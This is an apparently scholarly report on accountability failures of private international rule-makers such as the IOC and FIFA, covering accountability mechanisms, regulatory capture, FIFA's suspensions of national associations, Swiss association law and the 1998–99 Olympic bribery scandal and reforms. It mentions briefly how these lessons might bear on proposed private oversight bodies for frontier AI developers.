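# Accountability Failures of Private International Rule-Makers and Their Lessons for AI Oversight

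## Private bodies that make international rules, and what holding them to account means

Private associations write many of the rules that people and firms follow across borders. FIFA, the world governing body of football, writes the regulations under which national teams, clubs and players compete internationally. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also a private body, had adopted more than 13,000 standards for products and processes, according to *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005). Governments sometimes comply with these bodies' demands too. Before the 2012 London Olympics, the British Parliament passed an act restricting the commercial use of words such as "games", "2012" and "London" close together. *Sport without referees?* (Nelson and Cottrell, 2015) cites this as an example of a host state policing the brand of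 the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the Swiss-registered association that owns the Games.

No treaty created these bodies, and the public cannot vote their leaders out. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that national law usually treats them as clubs. But they have far more influence than a domestic club, because public institutions are scarce at the international level.

### Three kinds of body

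A private transnational rule-maker is a non-governmental body whose rules people follow in many countries. FIFA, for example, has national football associations as its members, and governments have no vote in it.

In a hybrid body, governments and private parties share the board, the funding or the powers. One example is the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the worldwide code on banned substances in sport. Governments and the Olympic movement each provide half its money and have equal representation in its governance.

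A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency that can approve, change or veto them. The best-known American SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), it receives no government funding and is the only such association that securities traders are legally required to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA, whereas no government agency oversees FIFA in this way. Under the U.S. Code (2010), an SRO's rule change takes effect only if the SEC approves it or the statute otherwise permits it.

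Scholars disagree about the borderline cases. Kingsbury and colleagues classed WADA as private but the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet names and addresses, as a hybrid, because governments had gained considerable powers through its advisory committee. Muldoon (2020) also calls ICANN a hybrid, one that makes binding decisions without a treaty among states behind it. Casini's *Global Hybrid Public-Private Bodies*, however, treats WADA as emblematic of the hybrid form, and Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) report that scholars disagree about whether WADA is mainly private, mainly public or a mixture. This is partly because some scholars look at a body's structure and others at its function. Structure seems the more useful test for questions of oversight, because it shows who can withhold a vote or a payment. WADA is a hybrid by that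 test. ICANN is a private rule-maker, though one unusually exposed to government pressure, because its board takes advice from governments but gives them no vote.

Unlike private rule-makers, treaty organisations get their authority from states. States created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, finance them and sit on their executive boards. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, concluded from this that such organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or informal networks of officials, contrary to most public criticism. Their critics' real objection is that they answer to powerful states and hardly at all to the people affected by their decisions. Companies have owners who want a profit and, usually, customers who can take their money elsewhere. FIFA has no shareholders, and a broadcaster that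 dislikes its conduct cannot buy a World Cup from anyone else.

### What accountability requires

Grant and Keohane define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether those others have met the standards, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Nelson and Cottrell, using a later formula from Allen Buchanan and Keohane, shorten this to standards, information and sanctions. The three parts depend on each other. If a federation publishes its full accounts but has no rule on gifts, its critics have no standard for judging a gift. Even with such a rule, someone must be able to see the payments and someone must be able to remove the official who took them.

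Under this definition, holding an actor to account requires a right to do so, so a state that forces another to back down, or a trading partner that drives a hard bargain, constrains the other party without holding it to account. In Grant and Keohane's usage, accountability always operates after the fact, whereas checks and balances stop an action before it happens. For example, the American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism. The SEC's power to block an SRO's rule is therefore a check. A private rule-maker that faces no such check can still be penalized later, but only if somebody notices the abuse and is able to punish it.

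Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who has the right to judge power-holders. Under what they call delegation, power-holders answer to those who gave them the power. Under participation, they answer to those whom their decisions affect. National elections satisfy both at once, which is perhaps why the difference is easy to overlook. In international bodies, the two groups differ. The World Bank can answer to the US Treasury or to poor people in the countries it lends to, and these may want opposite things. A FIFA president who has kept the member associations content can claim with some justification to be accountable, but a labourer on a World Cup building site can deny it with equal justification.

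Participation is also difficult because nobody has defined which public should take part. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They conclude that copying national democracy at the global level will not work for now, and that reformers should start from existing mechanisms.

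### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven of these. Each puts the power to punish in different hands, and each has its own way of failing.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | Penalty | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | Loss of post, pay or prospects | Somebody ranking above the person at fault |
| Supervisory | An outside organisation acting as principal, usually a state | Limits on action, loss of office | Formal authority over the body and the will to use it |
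| Fiscal | Funders | Smaller budget | A body that depends on the money, and reports on how it spends it |
| Legal | Courts and similar tribunals | Anything from restricted powers to criminal penalties | A formal rule, jurisdiction, and a party able to bring the case |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lost sales, lost or dearer capital | Public information and somewhere else to go |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Lost cooperation and support | Peers whose cooperation the body wants |
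| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige | Wide publicity and a body that cares about its name |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely heavily on delegation. They tend to be more formal than the other types, and whether they apply depends on how a body is set up. For example, fiscal accountability depends on who funds the body. Nelson and Cottrell compare the IOC with the International Committee of the Red Cross, another private organisation in Switzerland. In 2009 governments made over 80 per cent of the contributions to the Red Cross committee, so they could in principle have cut their funding. The IOC relies on sponsorship and broadcasting rights, so governments have no contributions to cut. Hierarchical accountability is more obviously limited, because it can be used to discipline a federation's staff but not its president.

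Market, peer and reputational accountability involve participation, though by quite different people. Grant and Keohane stress that "the market" means actual investors and buyers. In the late 1990s activists attacked the sportswear company Nike over sweatshop labour at its contractors, and Nike was vulnerable, whether or not it had broken a law, because it had a brand to protect. Their example of peer accountability is the campaign group Greenpeace, which alleged in 1995 that Shell's Brent Spar oil installation held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell estimated. Greenpeace later had to admit a large error, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Grant and Keohane argue that if a group raises too many false alarms of that kind, other groups, journalists and donors stop listening to it.

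All three of these need widely available information. But Grant and Keohane argue that openness achieves little without agreed standards and a distribution of power that lets somebody impose sanctions fairly consistently, because weak actors may be unable to act on even complete information.

Nelson and Cottrell think very few of the seven accountability mechanisms can reach the IOC. States recognise it as the sole authority over the Olympics, much as if it were a treaty organisation, but its legal form as a private association shields it from supervisory and fiscal control. It has no obvious peers, and the Games are too valuable for sponsors to abandon lightly, which leaves reputation as the strongest candidate. Pielke (2013) applied the same seven mechanisms to FIFA in *How can FIFA be held accountable?* and thought the courts offered the best opening. The disagreement matters for reform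 because a body can manage its reputation with publicity and a new ethics code, but it is much harder to satisfy a criminal court that way.

### Why overseers who could act do not

Most failures of delegation stem from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal (such as a government or the member associations of a federation) hands a task to an agent (such as the federation's president and staff) and wants it done as the principal would do it. The agent, who handles the work every day, knows where the money went and which complaints never reached a committee, while the principal knows mostly what the agent reports. Closing that gap takes auditors and investigators, who have to be paid. The agent may also want different things from the principal. Nelson and Cottrell cite research on international organisations in which officials sought autonomy, resisted costly reforms or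 had different priorities from the states that employed them.

The cost of monitoring an agent is a much bigger obstacle when the agent has many principals. Suppose a federation has 200 members, and a proper investigation would cost $1 million and recover $5 million for the members to share equally. Together they would gain $4 million, but each member's share of the recovered money would be only $25,000, so no single member will pay for the investigation. Unless the members can agree to split the bill, the investigation won't happen, and the agent can predict this.

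Grant and Keohane warn against taking the model, which comes from the relation between employer and employee, too literally. Officeholders, unlike employees, make rules that bind the people who appointed them. A national football association votes for FIFA's leadership but is also subject to FIFA's discipline, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Obedience is also not always desirable in an agent. A judge who did whatever the appointing government wanted would be a bad judge, and an anti-doping agency that did whatever the sports federations wanted would be a bad agency. Grant and Keohane prefer to call such agents trustees, who may defy those who appointed them as long as they stay within the limits of the office and serve its purpose. Disobedience then no longer proves abuse, and overseers have to argue about what the office's purpose is.

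Nelson and Cottrell doubt that a body with many potential overseers is safer than a body with one. States could boycott the Olympics or refuse to host them, sponsors could withhold their money, athletes could stay at home, and other organisations could attack the IOC in the press. Each has some claim to oversee the IOC, but none has a clear duty to do so. This makes collective action harder, and each can more easily excuse doing nothing when others ought to be acting too. The symbolic value of the Games adds to the problem, because people who love an event will tolerate a lot from its organisers. Juan Antonio Samaranch, then the IOC's president, once suggested that the organisation was accountable to the world, which in practice committed it to nobody in particular.

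A simpler explanation would be that sport is not important enough for states to bother. Nelson and Cottrell reply that states have repeatedly used the Games for political ends and that IOC decisions have real effects on them. That is a fair reply, but a government can care about winning medals, or about who competes under which flag, without caring how the IOC spends its money. Their evidence also comes from one organisation; they suggest that ICANN, private military firms and the Vatican raise similar problems, but do not test this. Finally, scattered overseers hinder each other only when they must act together to succeed, whereas a prosecutor with jurisdiction over a bribe, for example, can act without the sponsors' agreement.

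### Two kinds of capture

So far the overseers have been absent, ignorant or passive. They can also be captured. A regulator is captured when those it regulates, or its own leaders, control it and use it against the purpose it was given.

In the familiar form of capture, a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Those firms care far more about its decisions than any member of the public does, and they employ the specialists it needs to consult and often later hires. If they also fund the regulator or fill its board, they don't need to bribe anyone. The regulator comes to see the industry's problems roughly as the industry does, and never drafts rules that would hurt the industry.

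Leaders can capture a body without the help of a powerful industry, by gaining control of the committees, information and elections that should restrain them. Nelson and Cottrell describe the outcome at the IOC as an agent that keeps control over its own oversight. In federations whose members vote, the most common tool is patronage, which means using the body's money or posts to win the votes of the members who are meant to control its leaders. Patronage reverses the principal-agent problem. Members may know what the president is doing and still vote for another term because their grants depend on it.

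Distinguishing capture by a body's leaders from capture by industry matters because a reform that addresses one can worsen the other. Giving members more power seems an obvious way to curb leaders who have captured a body, but in an industry body the members are the regulated firms, so the same reform would give them control of their regulator. Outsiders may help against both kinds of capture, but only if neither the leaders nor the industry chooses them.

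The record of sport therefore cannot be applied directly to artificial intelligence, where several proposals for private or hybrid safety bodies take FINRA as their model. Some failures may have needed conditions that such a body would lack, such as an electorate of some two hundred national associations living partly on grants, or an event that much of the world wants to watch. Others may need only an industry whose companies understand their products far better than their overseers do, pay for their own regulator, and answer to no second one. A failure mode is a repeatable way in which oversight breaks down, stated with the conditions it needs. Applying the record to AI requires identifying which failure modes come from features that a body overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would share.

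## How sports bodies gained authority over athletes and governments, 1894 to 1998

The IOC was founded in 1894 and FIFA in 1904. Both began as clubs of volunteers who wanted to organise contests between countries, which states did not then regulate. García García and Meier, in *Protecting Private Transnational Authority against Public Intervention*, argue that federations like these owed much of their later power to arriving first. By the time governments took a serious interest in international sport, the clubs already ran the competitions and had written the rules.

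Governments then strengthened the international sports federations. During decolonisation, taking part in international competitions came to count as a sign of sovereign statehood, which gave new states a reason to join. Each new member made membership more valuable to the others and left fewer countries for a rival federation to recruit. García García and Meier call this a kind of implicit delegation, because states that sent teams accepted the federations' claim to regulate international sport without ever formally giving them that authority.

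FIFA's members are 211 national associations, grouped into six continental confederations, according to Hock and Gomtsian's *Private order building* (2018). The IOC's members are individuals, and Windholz and Hodge point out in *International Sports Regulation* that they represent the IOC in their countries and are not their countries' delegates to it. Despite this difference, the two bodies control their sports in much the same way.

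### One federation per sport and per country

Sports bodies gain control first by choosing which organisations to recognise. The IOC recognises one international federation for each Olympic sport and one national Olympic committee for each country. Each international federation recognises one national association per country, with a few exceptions such as the four British football associations. In football, only the recognised association can enter a team in World Cup qualifying. A breakaway association might be better run, but few good players would join it because it couldn't offer them international football. García García and Meier call access to world football a "club good", a benefit that many members can enjoy at once but that the club can deny to outsiders.

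Recognition gives FIFA power over national associations. Athletes are not members of FIFA, so its rules reach them through what Windholz and Hodge describe as a series of cascading contracts. FIFA's statutes oblige each national association to follow FIFA's rules and impose them on its leagues and clubs, which in turn impose them on players and officials. FIFA can therefore discipline even a second-division player who has never read its statutes. The contracts generally limit an athlete's freedom to change employers and to speak publicly. They also almost always require the athlete to take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal that the IOC set up in the 1980s.

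The same rules also reach suppliers, sponsors and media companies that belong to no federation, because they sign contracts that incorporate the federation's regulations. Baddeley (2022), in *The application of antitrust legislation by Swiss Courts*, calls this a spill-over effect. She also observes that federations rarely need a state to enforce their decisions. To carry out a suspension, a federation only has to tell the organisers under it not to admit the athlete. It can usually collect fines without a state too, since an athlete who refuses to pay can lose the right to compete.

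Federations control permission to compete, which prevents wealthy promoters from hiring athletes directly and staging rival events. FIFA requires its confederations to ensure that nobody holds an international club competition without the confederation's consent and FIFA's approval. Hock and Gomtsian write that, in practice, consent depends on accepting FIFA's rules. Some federations added penalties for individual athletes. The International Skating Union, for instance, could ban skaters for life if they raced in unauthorised events, a rule that later brought it into conflict with European competition law.

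A federation rarely has to impose such a ban. A rival league needs many good athletes at once, and the first to sign would risk a place at the Olympics or the World Cup for a league that might never start. If all the best athletes left together, the ban would probably hurt the federation more than the athletes, but they would have to trust each other to go through with it.

### How FIFA makes a government back down

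Governments are harder to deter than promoters, because a parliament can change the law under which a national association operates. FIFA has a contract with the association but not with the parliament, and its statutes require members to be independent of third parties, including governments. If a government interferes, FIFA can suspend the association, even when the association is the victim. The country's teams and clubs then cannot play international football until the government gives way.

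Greece is the clearest example. A conservative government came to power there in 2004 and later gave sports federations six months to change their statutes, including their election systems. The chairman of the Hellenic Football Federation thought the changes would hurt his chances of re-election. The federation held its elections under the old system, and the sports minister responded by withholding all its state funding. The federation complained to FIFA. In September 2005, as García García and Meier recount, FIFA's congress gave Greece until 15 July 2006 to amend its legislation. Poland and Portugal received the same deadline.

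On 3 July 2006 FIFA's emergency committee, a small group of officials from the six confederations, suspended Greece, then the European champions. The suspension covered every Greek club, player and official as well as the national team, according to The Irish Times' *Fifa suspends Greek FA indefinitely*. The deputy sports minister, George Orfanos, insisted on the government's right to regulate, but public pressure grew until the prime minister intervened personally. Parliament passed an amendment late on 11 July. Orfanos sent a copy to FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, the next morning, according to the Birmingham Post's *Threat to Greece friendly lifted*, and FIFA lifted the suspension that day.

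The amendment left all matters of football's organisation to the federation, under its own statutes and those of FIFA and UEFA, the European confederation, even where the national sports law provided otherwise. Parliament thus gave the rules of two private associations in Switzerland priority over its own legislation, eight days after the country lost access to international football.

The two sides disagreed about the law's purpose. Oneindia's *FIFA lifts ban on Greek federation* (2006) reported FIFA's objection that it gave the government too much say in setting up a new Super League and in electing the federation's officers. Play the Game's *Greek politicians exempted football from new law after FIFA pressure* recorded that Orfanos called the law a pioneering attempt to improve transparency. He had some reason to think football needed it, since only 8.5 per cent of 1,500 Greeks surveyed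 that year believed the professional game was clean. García García and Meier conclude that the government was trying to put party allies in charge of football. Both views may be right, but FIFA's rule did not distinguish between them, so a government that wanted honest accounts would have faced the same suspension as one that wanted jobs for its friends.

FIFA had already won twice in Greece with threats alone, and it soon did the same in Poland and Spain.

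| Conflict | What the government wanted | What FIFA did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1993 | New procedures for appointing referees and disciplinary courts, after match-fixing scandals | Threatened a suspension that would have cost Greece the 1994 World Cup | The government abandoned the bill |
| Greece, 2001 | More state oversight of professional sport | Threatened suspension and set deadlines only weeks away | The government weakened the law, after agreeing to an action plan that FIFA had proposed |
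| Poland, 2007 and 2008 | Temporary state management of an association with endemic corruption | Threatened suspension, while UEFA threatened to take away the 2012 European Championship | The government withdrew its managers both times |
| Spain, 2008 | Elections early in the year, under an order that covered all sports | Blatter told the press that FIFA could suspend Spain within six hours | The federation voted in November, and the government did not enforce the order |

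In June 2009, the newly elected board of Poland's football association tried to suspend all further investigation of corruption in Polish football. Only a vote of the association's general assembly stopped it.

García García and Meier attribute these retreats to governments' fear of voters. In 1995 the Spanish authorities relegated two clubs, Sevilla and Celta de Vigo, for insolvency, but reversed the decision after more than 250,000 people demonstrated. A minister whose actions keep the country out of a World Cup can expect a stronger backlash. The national association knows this, so it can bring in FIFA whenever it is losing an argument at home. The explanation is plausible but remains an inference, because FIFA and the three governments did not respond to the researchers' requests, and the case studies rest on documents and press reports.

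Their wider, more systematic count covers 24 FIFA suspensions of national associations between 2003 and 2013, 19 of them triggered by government interference. Of the 18 interference suspensions with a known end date, half lasted 40 days or less. Windholz and Hodge cite the count as showing that governments backed down every time, which overstates the evidence. The outcomes in Ethiopia and Peru are unknown, Macau's suspension ended after unspecified negotiations, and Madagascar's own supreme court annulled the offending decree. Still, no government on the list is known to have forced FIFA to back down.

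It also leaves out cases where a threat was enough, so it probably understates FIFA's influence. García García and Meier credit only one public authority, the European Union, with some success against football's governing bodies, and even the EU made large concessions. The EU's size must have helped, because FIFA can suspend Greece for a fortnight without much loss, but suspending every EU member would ruin its own tournaments.

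FIFA has continued to use the method. ESPN's *Greece escapes suspension as FIFA satisfied by changes* reported that a later Greek law against violence and match-fixing passed only after the government had taken account of FIFA's and UEFA's proposals. Suspensions don't always work quickly. FIFA (2022) announced the return of Pakistan's federation 14 months after suspending it, once the committee running it had regained control of its premises and could manage its finances.

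### The case for autonomy

Sports officials have a serious argument for their autonomy. International competition requires the same rules everywhere, and those rules would soon diverge if two hundred legislatures could amend them. Thomas Bach, then the IOC's president, made this argument to the United Nations General Assembly in 2013. His predecessor, Jacques Rogge, had said in 2010 that autonomy meant, among other things, that governments should not interfere with fair elections within sports bodies or force the selection of coaches or athletes, but that it did not put sport above the law.

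Iraq's government dissolved all the country's sports organisations by decree in 2008, and Brunei's government dissolved its football association and created a new one under state control. In both countries the threat to sport came from the state, and FIFA's suspension was perhaps the only sanction anyone could impose.

Hock and Gomtsian give two reasons why a private order, a system of rules that a private body makes and enforces, can outperform public regulation. Its rule-makers know the field, so they can write specialised rules and settle disputes quickly. The people subject to the rules are also more closely involved in making them, so the rules fit their needs better. The second reason is weaker in sport than in a typical trade association, because only national associations, not players, can vote in FIFA's congress.

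The need for uniform rules is a convincing argument for international control of the offside law, and nearly as convincing for transfers between countries. It does much less to justify FIFA's stance in Spain, where the dispute was over the month of a federation's election, or in Poland, where the state was acting against corruption. Matches between countries would have continued as before if either government had prevailed. The better argument is that FIFA cannot easily tell an honest intervention from a political takeover, so it opposes both. That might be a sensible policy if someone else were checking the associations FIFA protects.

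Hock and Gomtsian also argue that states deserve much of the credit for the success of football's private order. States granted football privileges. For example, its rules generally prevent a player from leaving a club before the contract expires without just cause or compensation, whereas ordinary employees can resign with notice. State law does not let associations of lawyers impose anything similar on lawyers who want to leave their firms. Swiss courts and authorities were also reluctant to intervene in the affairs of private associations, and other governments treated sport as a special case. In Hock and Gomtsian's account, the first major intervention by a public authority was the European Court of Justice's Bosman ruling on transfers in 1995, 91 years after FIFA was founded.

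This seems to conflict with García García and Meier's picture of a private body that dictates to states, but both accounts can hold because states differ in their power over FIFA. Greece had little power alone, since it could not stop tolerating FIFA without losing access to international football. Switzerland, where FIFA has its seat, could have changed the law under which FIFA exists. Hock and Gomtsian want states to treat a private order much as civil society treats a government, intervening when powerful insiders have captured it and otherwise leaving it alone. A state can follow that advice only if it can detect the capture, and Swiss law gave Switzerland few means of doing so.

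### What Swiss law requires

The IOC and FIFA are both associations under the Swiss Civil Code, the same legal form as a choir or a chess club. The rules for associations take up only about twenty articles in Legislationline's *Civil Code of the Swiss Confederation* (1907), an English text of the version in force in 2017. An association needs a non-commercial purpose and written articles of association that state its objects, resources and organisation. Baddeley explains that it may run a large business as long as the proceeds serve that purpose. It must keep accounts, but it needs a full external audit only if, for two years in a row, it exceeds two of three thresholds: CHF 10 million in assets, CHF 20 million in turnover and 50 full-time staff.

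The Code leaves nearly everything else to the members. Their general meeting is the supreme body. It appoints and supervises the committee and can dismiss it at any time. One-fifth of the members can demand a meeting. Members have equal votes unless the association's articles say otherwise, and no member may vote on its own transactions with the association. These provisions of the Code do not require an association to publish its accounts, limit its president's time in office or put an outsider on its committee.

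Public authorities hardly check the rules that an association makes. If an association has to register, Baddeley writes, the registrar checks only that its documents contain the mandatory items, and no authority examines whether its sporting rules comply with competition law. Foundations, by contrast, have a state supervisor that must make sure they use their assets for the declared purpose. Swiss law therefore provides a public supervisor for the anti-doping agency WADA, which is a foundation, but not for FIFA, which is an association.

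A member's main protection is Article 75 of the Swiss Civil Code. Any member who did not consent to a resolution that breaks the law or the association's own articles can challenge it in court within one month of learning of it. The one-month limit was still in the January 2026 text (Lawbrary, *Swiss Civil Code*). Baddeley adds that clubs and athletes can also use this right, as members of the association's members. According to Baddeley, an association cannot abolish the right, but a valid arbitration clause can send the case to a tribunal instead of a court.

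This check is weaker in practice than on paper, because a month is very little time for an athlete with no lawyer to prepare a case against an international federation. A national association has more resources but also more to lose, because it depends on the federation for its matches. An association's articles may even allow it to exclude a member without giving reasons, and the member then cannot contest the reasons in court.

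For a long time, Swiss judges regarded sport as a leisure activity outside the law. In early cases they declined to review any of the rules by which federations organised their sports, including those on transfers and sanctions. This changed as sport became a livelihood, particularly from the 1980s, and judges corrected some procedures and transfer rules that violated workers' rights. By then federations had begun to move their disputes to arbitration.

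Switzerland gave sports bodies privileges as well as freedom. Pierre de Coubertin, the IOC's founder, moved its headquarters to Lausanne in 1915 and refused to have it treated as a simple association. Mrkonjic (2013), in *AGGIS*, traces the negotiations that followed. In 1923 the city and the canton exempted IOC members from municipal and cantonal taxes. In 1981 the federal government exempted the IOC from direct federal tax and lifted the limit on its foreign staff, partly because other countries were competing to host it. It extended the federal tax exemption to the international federations in 2008, although FIFA, based in Zurich since 1932, still paid about $5 million in tax in 2011. Switzerland has always refused to give sports bodies diplomatic immunity, so its police can search their offices.

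For much of this period, Swiss police would have had few grounds to charge anyone over bribery in sport. Until 2000, Switzerland did not prosecute the bribery of foreign public officials, and companies could deduct such bribes from their taxes. The later law did not cover sports officials, because they were not public officials. Mrkonjic found that, as of 2013, the law on private bribery did not cover payments for a sports official's vote either, because these did not count as unfair competition between businesses.

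### Television money in a members' club

These arrangements might have mattered little if television and sponsorship had not turned the World Cup and the Olympics into major businesses from the 1970s. FIFA's members helped drive this change. García García and Meier write that as former colonies joined, the non-European associations pressed for more World Cup places and for financial and technical help. They elected leaders who promised to sell the tournament more aggressively, bring the income under FIFA's control and share it out.

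Members of an ordinary club pay its costs and can refuse if they dislike how the committee spends the money. Once broadcasters and sponsors were paying, FIFA no longer needed its members' subscriptions, and many of the smaller associations came to need FIFA's grants. For 2015 to 2018 it promised each association $1.25 million a year, about $1.05 billion in all, according to Windholz and Hodge. Swiss law relies on the general meeting to supervise the leadership, but FIFA's meeting now consisted largely of associations that the leadership was helping to fund, which gave the leadership ample opportunity for patronage.

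Commercial growth also made the old sanctions harsher. By 1990 a suspension could end a professional's career, whereas in 1910 it would have disrupted an amateur's summer. A country shut out of the World Cup now lost income as well as prestige. Yet the sports bodies kept the same legal form. A comment published by Play the Game (2015) argues that FIFA has little in common with a chess club, and that Switzerland recognised FIFA's public function but failed to give it legal consequences.

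The IOC wanted the privileges of a public body without the supervision. When Switzerland introduced value-added tax in 1995, Mrkonjic reports, the IOC asked for an exemption, and after a refusal the threat that it would leave the country resurfaced. In 1997 its president, Samaranch, asked for the IOC to be given the status of an intergovernmental organisation and was turned down. The following year the Swiss government accepted that the IOC served public purposes and approved the tax exemption. A couple of months later the IOC withdrew its request because it feared that parliament would reject the exemption, after reports of bribery in the choice of Salt Lake City for the Winter Olympics had brought it heavy criticism.

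## The Olympic bribery scandal and the reforms that followed, 1998 to 2026

The bribery reports that led the IOC to drop its request for a Swiss tax exemption began on 24 November 1998, when KTVX, a Salt Lake City television station, reported that the organisers of the city's 2002 Winter Games had been paying for Sonia Essomba to attend university in Washington. Her father, René, had been an IOC member from Cameroon, with a vote on where the Games were held. According to Mallon's *The Olympic Bribery Scandal*, reporters soon found 13 people who had received almost $400,000 in scholarship help since 1991, at least six of them close relatives of IOC members. On 12 December Marc Hodler, a Swiss IOC member, told the press that at least 5 to 7 per cent of the IOC's members had taken or solicited bribes, and that agents offered to deliver votes for a fee.

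### What the bidders gave

Salt Lake City lost the 1998 Winter Games to Nagano, and its bidders believed that Nagano had won by spending heavily to befriend IOC members. In October 1991 they made it their goal to build "long-term, vote influencing relationships" with the members.

Jean-Claude Ganga of the Republic of the Congo benefited most. The bidders paid him about $70,000 directly and spent over $115,000 on travel for him and his family. One of the organising committee's trustees helped him make $60,000 on a land deal. Ganga also received free hepatitis treatment, his mother-in-law a knee replacement and his wife cosmetic surgery. The son of the Swazi member David Sibandze received over $111,000. A communications firm employed the son of South Korea's Kim Un-yong, and the bid committee secretly reimbursed the firm for his salary. One consultant requested payments to a Zema Gadir, supposedly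 the daughter of the Sudanese member Zein El-Abdin Mohamed Ahmed Abdel Gadir. He had no daughter, and the name "Zema" matched his initials.

Estimates of the total differ. The IOC's inquiry, led by its vice-president Richard Pound, found close to $400,000 in benefits to 14 members, according to Sports Illustrated's *Breaking Point* (1999). Pound refused to call them bribes. The organising committee's ethics board found more than $1.2 million, spread over about a fifth of the IOC's members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Olympic problem*. The board's figure is higher at least partly because it also counted gifts and trips. The IOC expelled six members, and four others resigned. It also reprimanded another ten, according to Deseret News' *Chronology of the 2002 Games scandal*.

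Salt Lake City won on the first ballot in 1995, with 54 of 89 votes. It might well have won without the gifts, and nobody can show that they decided the result.

### Why the selection method invited gifts

About a hundred IOC members chose the host, and most lost nothing if they chose badly, because their countries were not bidding. The bidders stood to gain far more than a favour cost. If hosting is worth $1 billion to a city, and $1 million in gifts raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the gifts bring an expected gain of $10 million. A bidder who refuses to give them is at a disadvantage against rivals who do.

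IOC members voted by secret ballot, which normally discourages bribery because the briber cannot check how the recipient voted. But secrecy also meant that members never had to defend their votes and that nobody could match a gift to a vote. Bidders adapted by cultivating many members over several years. They could do this during members' visits to bidding cities, because an inspection at the host's expense is hard to distinguish from a holiday.

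The IOC also elected its own new members, so members would judge any colleague accused of taking gifts, and some of them had taken gifts themselves or owed their seats to the accused.

The IOC had standards and information about abuses, but it lacked a sanction because only the members could impose one. It had issued guidelines on gifts in 1988, and bidders were supposed to spend no more than $200 on each gift. After losing the contest for the 1996 Games, Toronto's bidders told the IOC in 1991 that 26 members had broken the rules on visits and that at least 18 had profited from the abuses, which cost Toronto perhaps $700,000 to $800,000. The IOC later replied that Toronto had named nobody. But according to the House Committee on Commerce's *The Olympics Site Selection Process* (2000), the Toronto report's author knew of no serious follow-up, and nobody asked to see Toronto's records, which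 were public. Atlanta, which won those Games, had kept files on members' tastes and spent more than $12,000 flying Samaranch's wife and a friend to the United States, a trip Samaranch knew about.

### What forced reform within a year

Local journalists, and then the world's press, published the names, amounts and copies of cheques that Toronto had left out, and the IOC could not dismiss these as rumour. Samaranch ordered a first review on 1 December 1998, a week after the KTVX report and three weeks before the US Justice Department opened its investigation. The press therefore deserves most of the credit for starting the process.

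Sponsors also threatened the IOC's income. US West, a sponsor of the 2002 Games, held back $5 million in January 1999 but paid it later that month. The president of John Hancock, an American insurer, said his company would withhold payments until the IOC reformed. Mallon records no sponsor cancelling a contract, so this pressure consisted mostly of public warnings.

Prosecutors could obtain evidence that private inquiries could not. In August 1999 David Simmons, the former head of the firm that had employed Kim's son, pleaded guilty to a tax offence and admitted that the job was a sham. But the law had little effect on the people who took the gifts. American law on foreign bribery covers payments to foreign officials and to officials of public international organisations. The IOC asked to be recognised as such an organisation, as an American review panel had recommended, but in December 1999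 the OECD, the group of rich countries that oversees the main anti-bribery treaty, replied that it did not qualify. Those accused of giving the gifts were not convicted either. In 2003 a federal judge acquitted the bid's leaders, Tom Welch and Dave Johnson, of all 15 charges.

The US Congress had no authority over the IOC, a Swiss association, but it could regulate the American companies that financed it. In April 1999 Representative Henry Waxman introduced a bill to bar those companies, including television networks, from paying the IOC until it adopted the reforms proposed by former senator George Mitchell's review panel. NBC alone had agreed to pay almost $3.5 billion for broadcasting rights up to 2008. The bill never passed, but in October the chairman of a House subcommittee effectively set a deadline by announcing that Samaranch would testify on 15 December. The IOC's members voted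 on the reforms on 11 and 12 December.

By March 1999, before Waxman's bill, the IOC had removed the ten members and set up a reform commission of 82 people, fewer than half of them IOC members. Congress therefore did not cause either step. But pressure from Congress probably explains why the IOC adopted all 50 of the commission's recommendations so quickly, and why its ban on visits went further than Mitchell had asked.

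All this pressure depended on American money and on bidders having kept their records. Nagano reportedly spent an average of $22,000 on each of 62 visiting IOC members, but it had destroyed its bid committee's files, and the investigation there stalled.

### The 1999 reforms

| Reform | What the IOC adopted | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics commission | Eight members, five of them from outside the IOC, to write a code and propose penalties | The IOC's own leaders decide on penalties |
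| Age limit | 70 for new members | Existing members could stay until 80 |
| Terms | Eight years for members; for the president, eight years and then at most four more | Members can seek re-election repeatedly, and those already serving had eight years before their first re-election vote |
| Athletes and other members | At most 115 members: 15 active athletes, 15 heads of international federations, 15 heads of national or continental Olympic bodies and 70 individuals | Existing members still vote on new ones |
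| Visits | Members no longer visit bidding cities, and bidders no longer visit members | A technical commission still inspects the cities |
| Published accounts | Externally audited figures on the IOC's funds for each Olympic cycle, with its grants to federations and national committees; audited disclosure of bid funding | The IOC only encourages federations and national committees to publish their own accounts |

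The Independent reported that many members had opposed the ban on visits because they wanted to see a city before choosing it, but only ten voted to keep the visits, according to CBS News. World Sailing's *IOC Set the Trend for the Future of Olympic Movement* (2002) recorded that the members confirmed the ban in 2002 by 108 votes to 6.

The new ethics code was looser than the old guidelines in one respect, because it allowed gifts "of nominal value" according to local custom without setting a maximum. Congresswoman Diana DeGette objected that this did nothing to prevent excesses like those of Salt Lake City. Under pressure, Samaranch promised the subcommittee that the IOC would ban all gifts from bidders.

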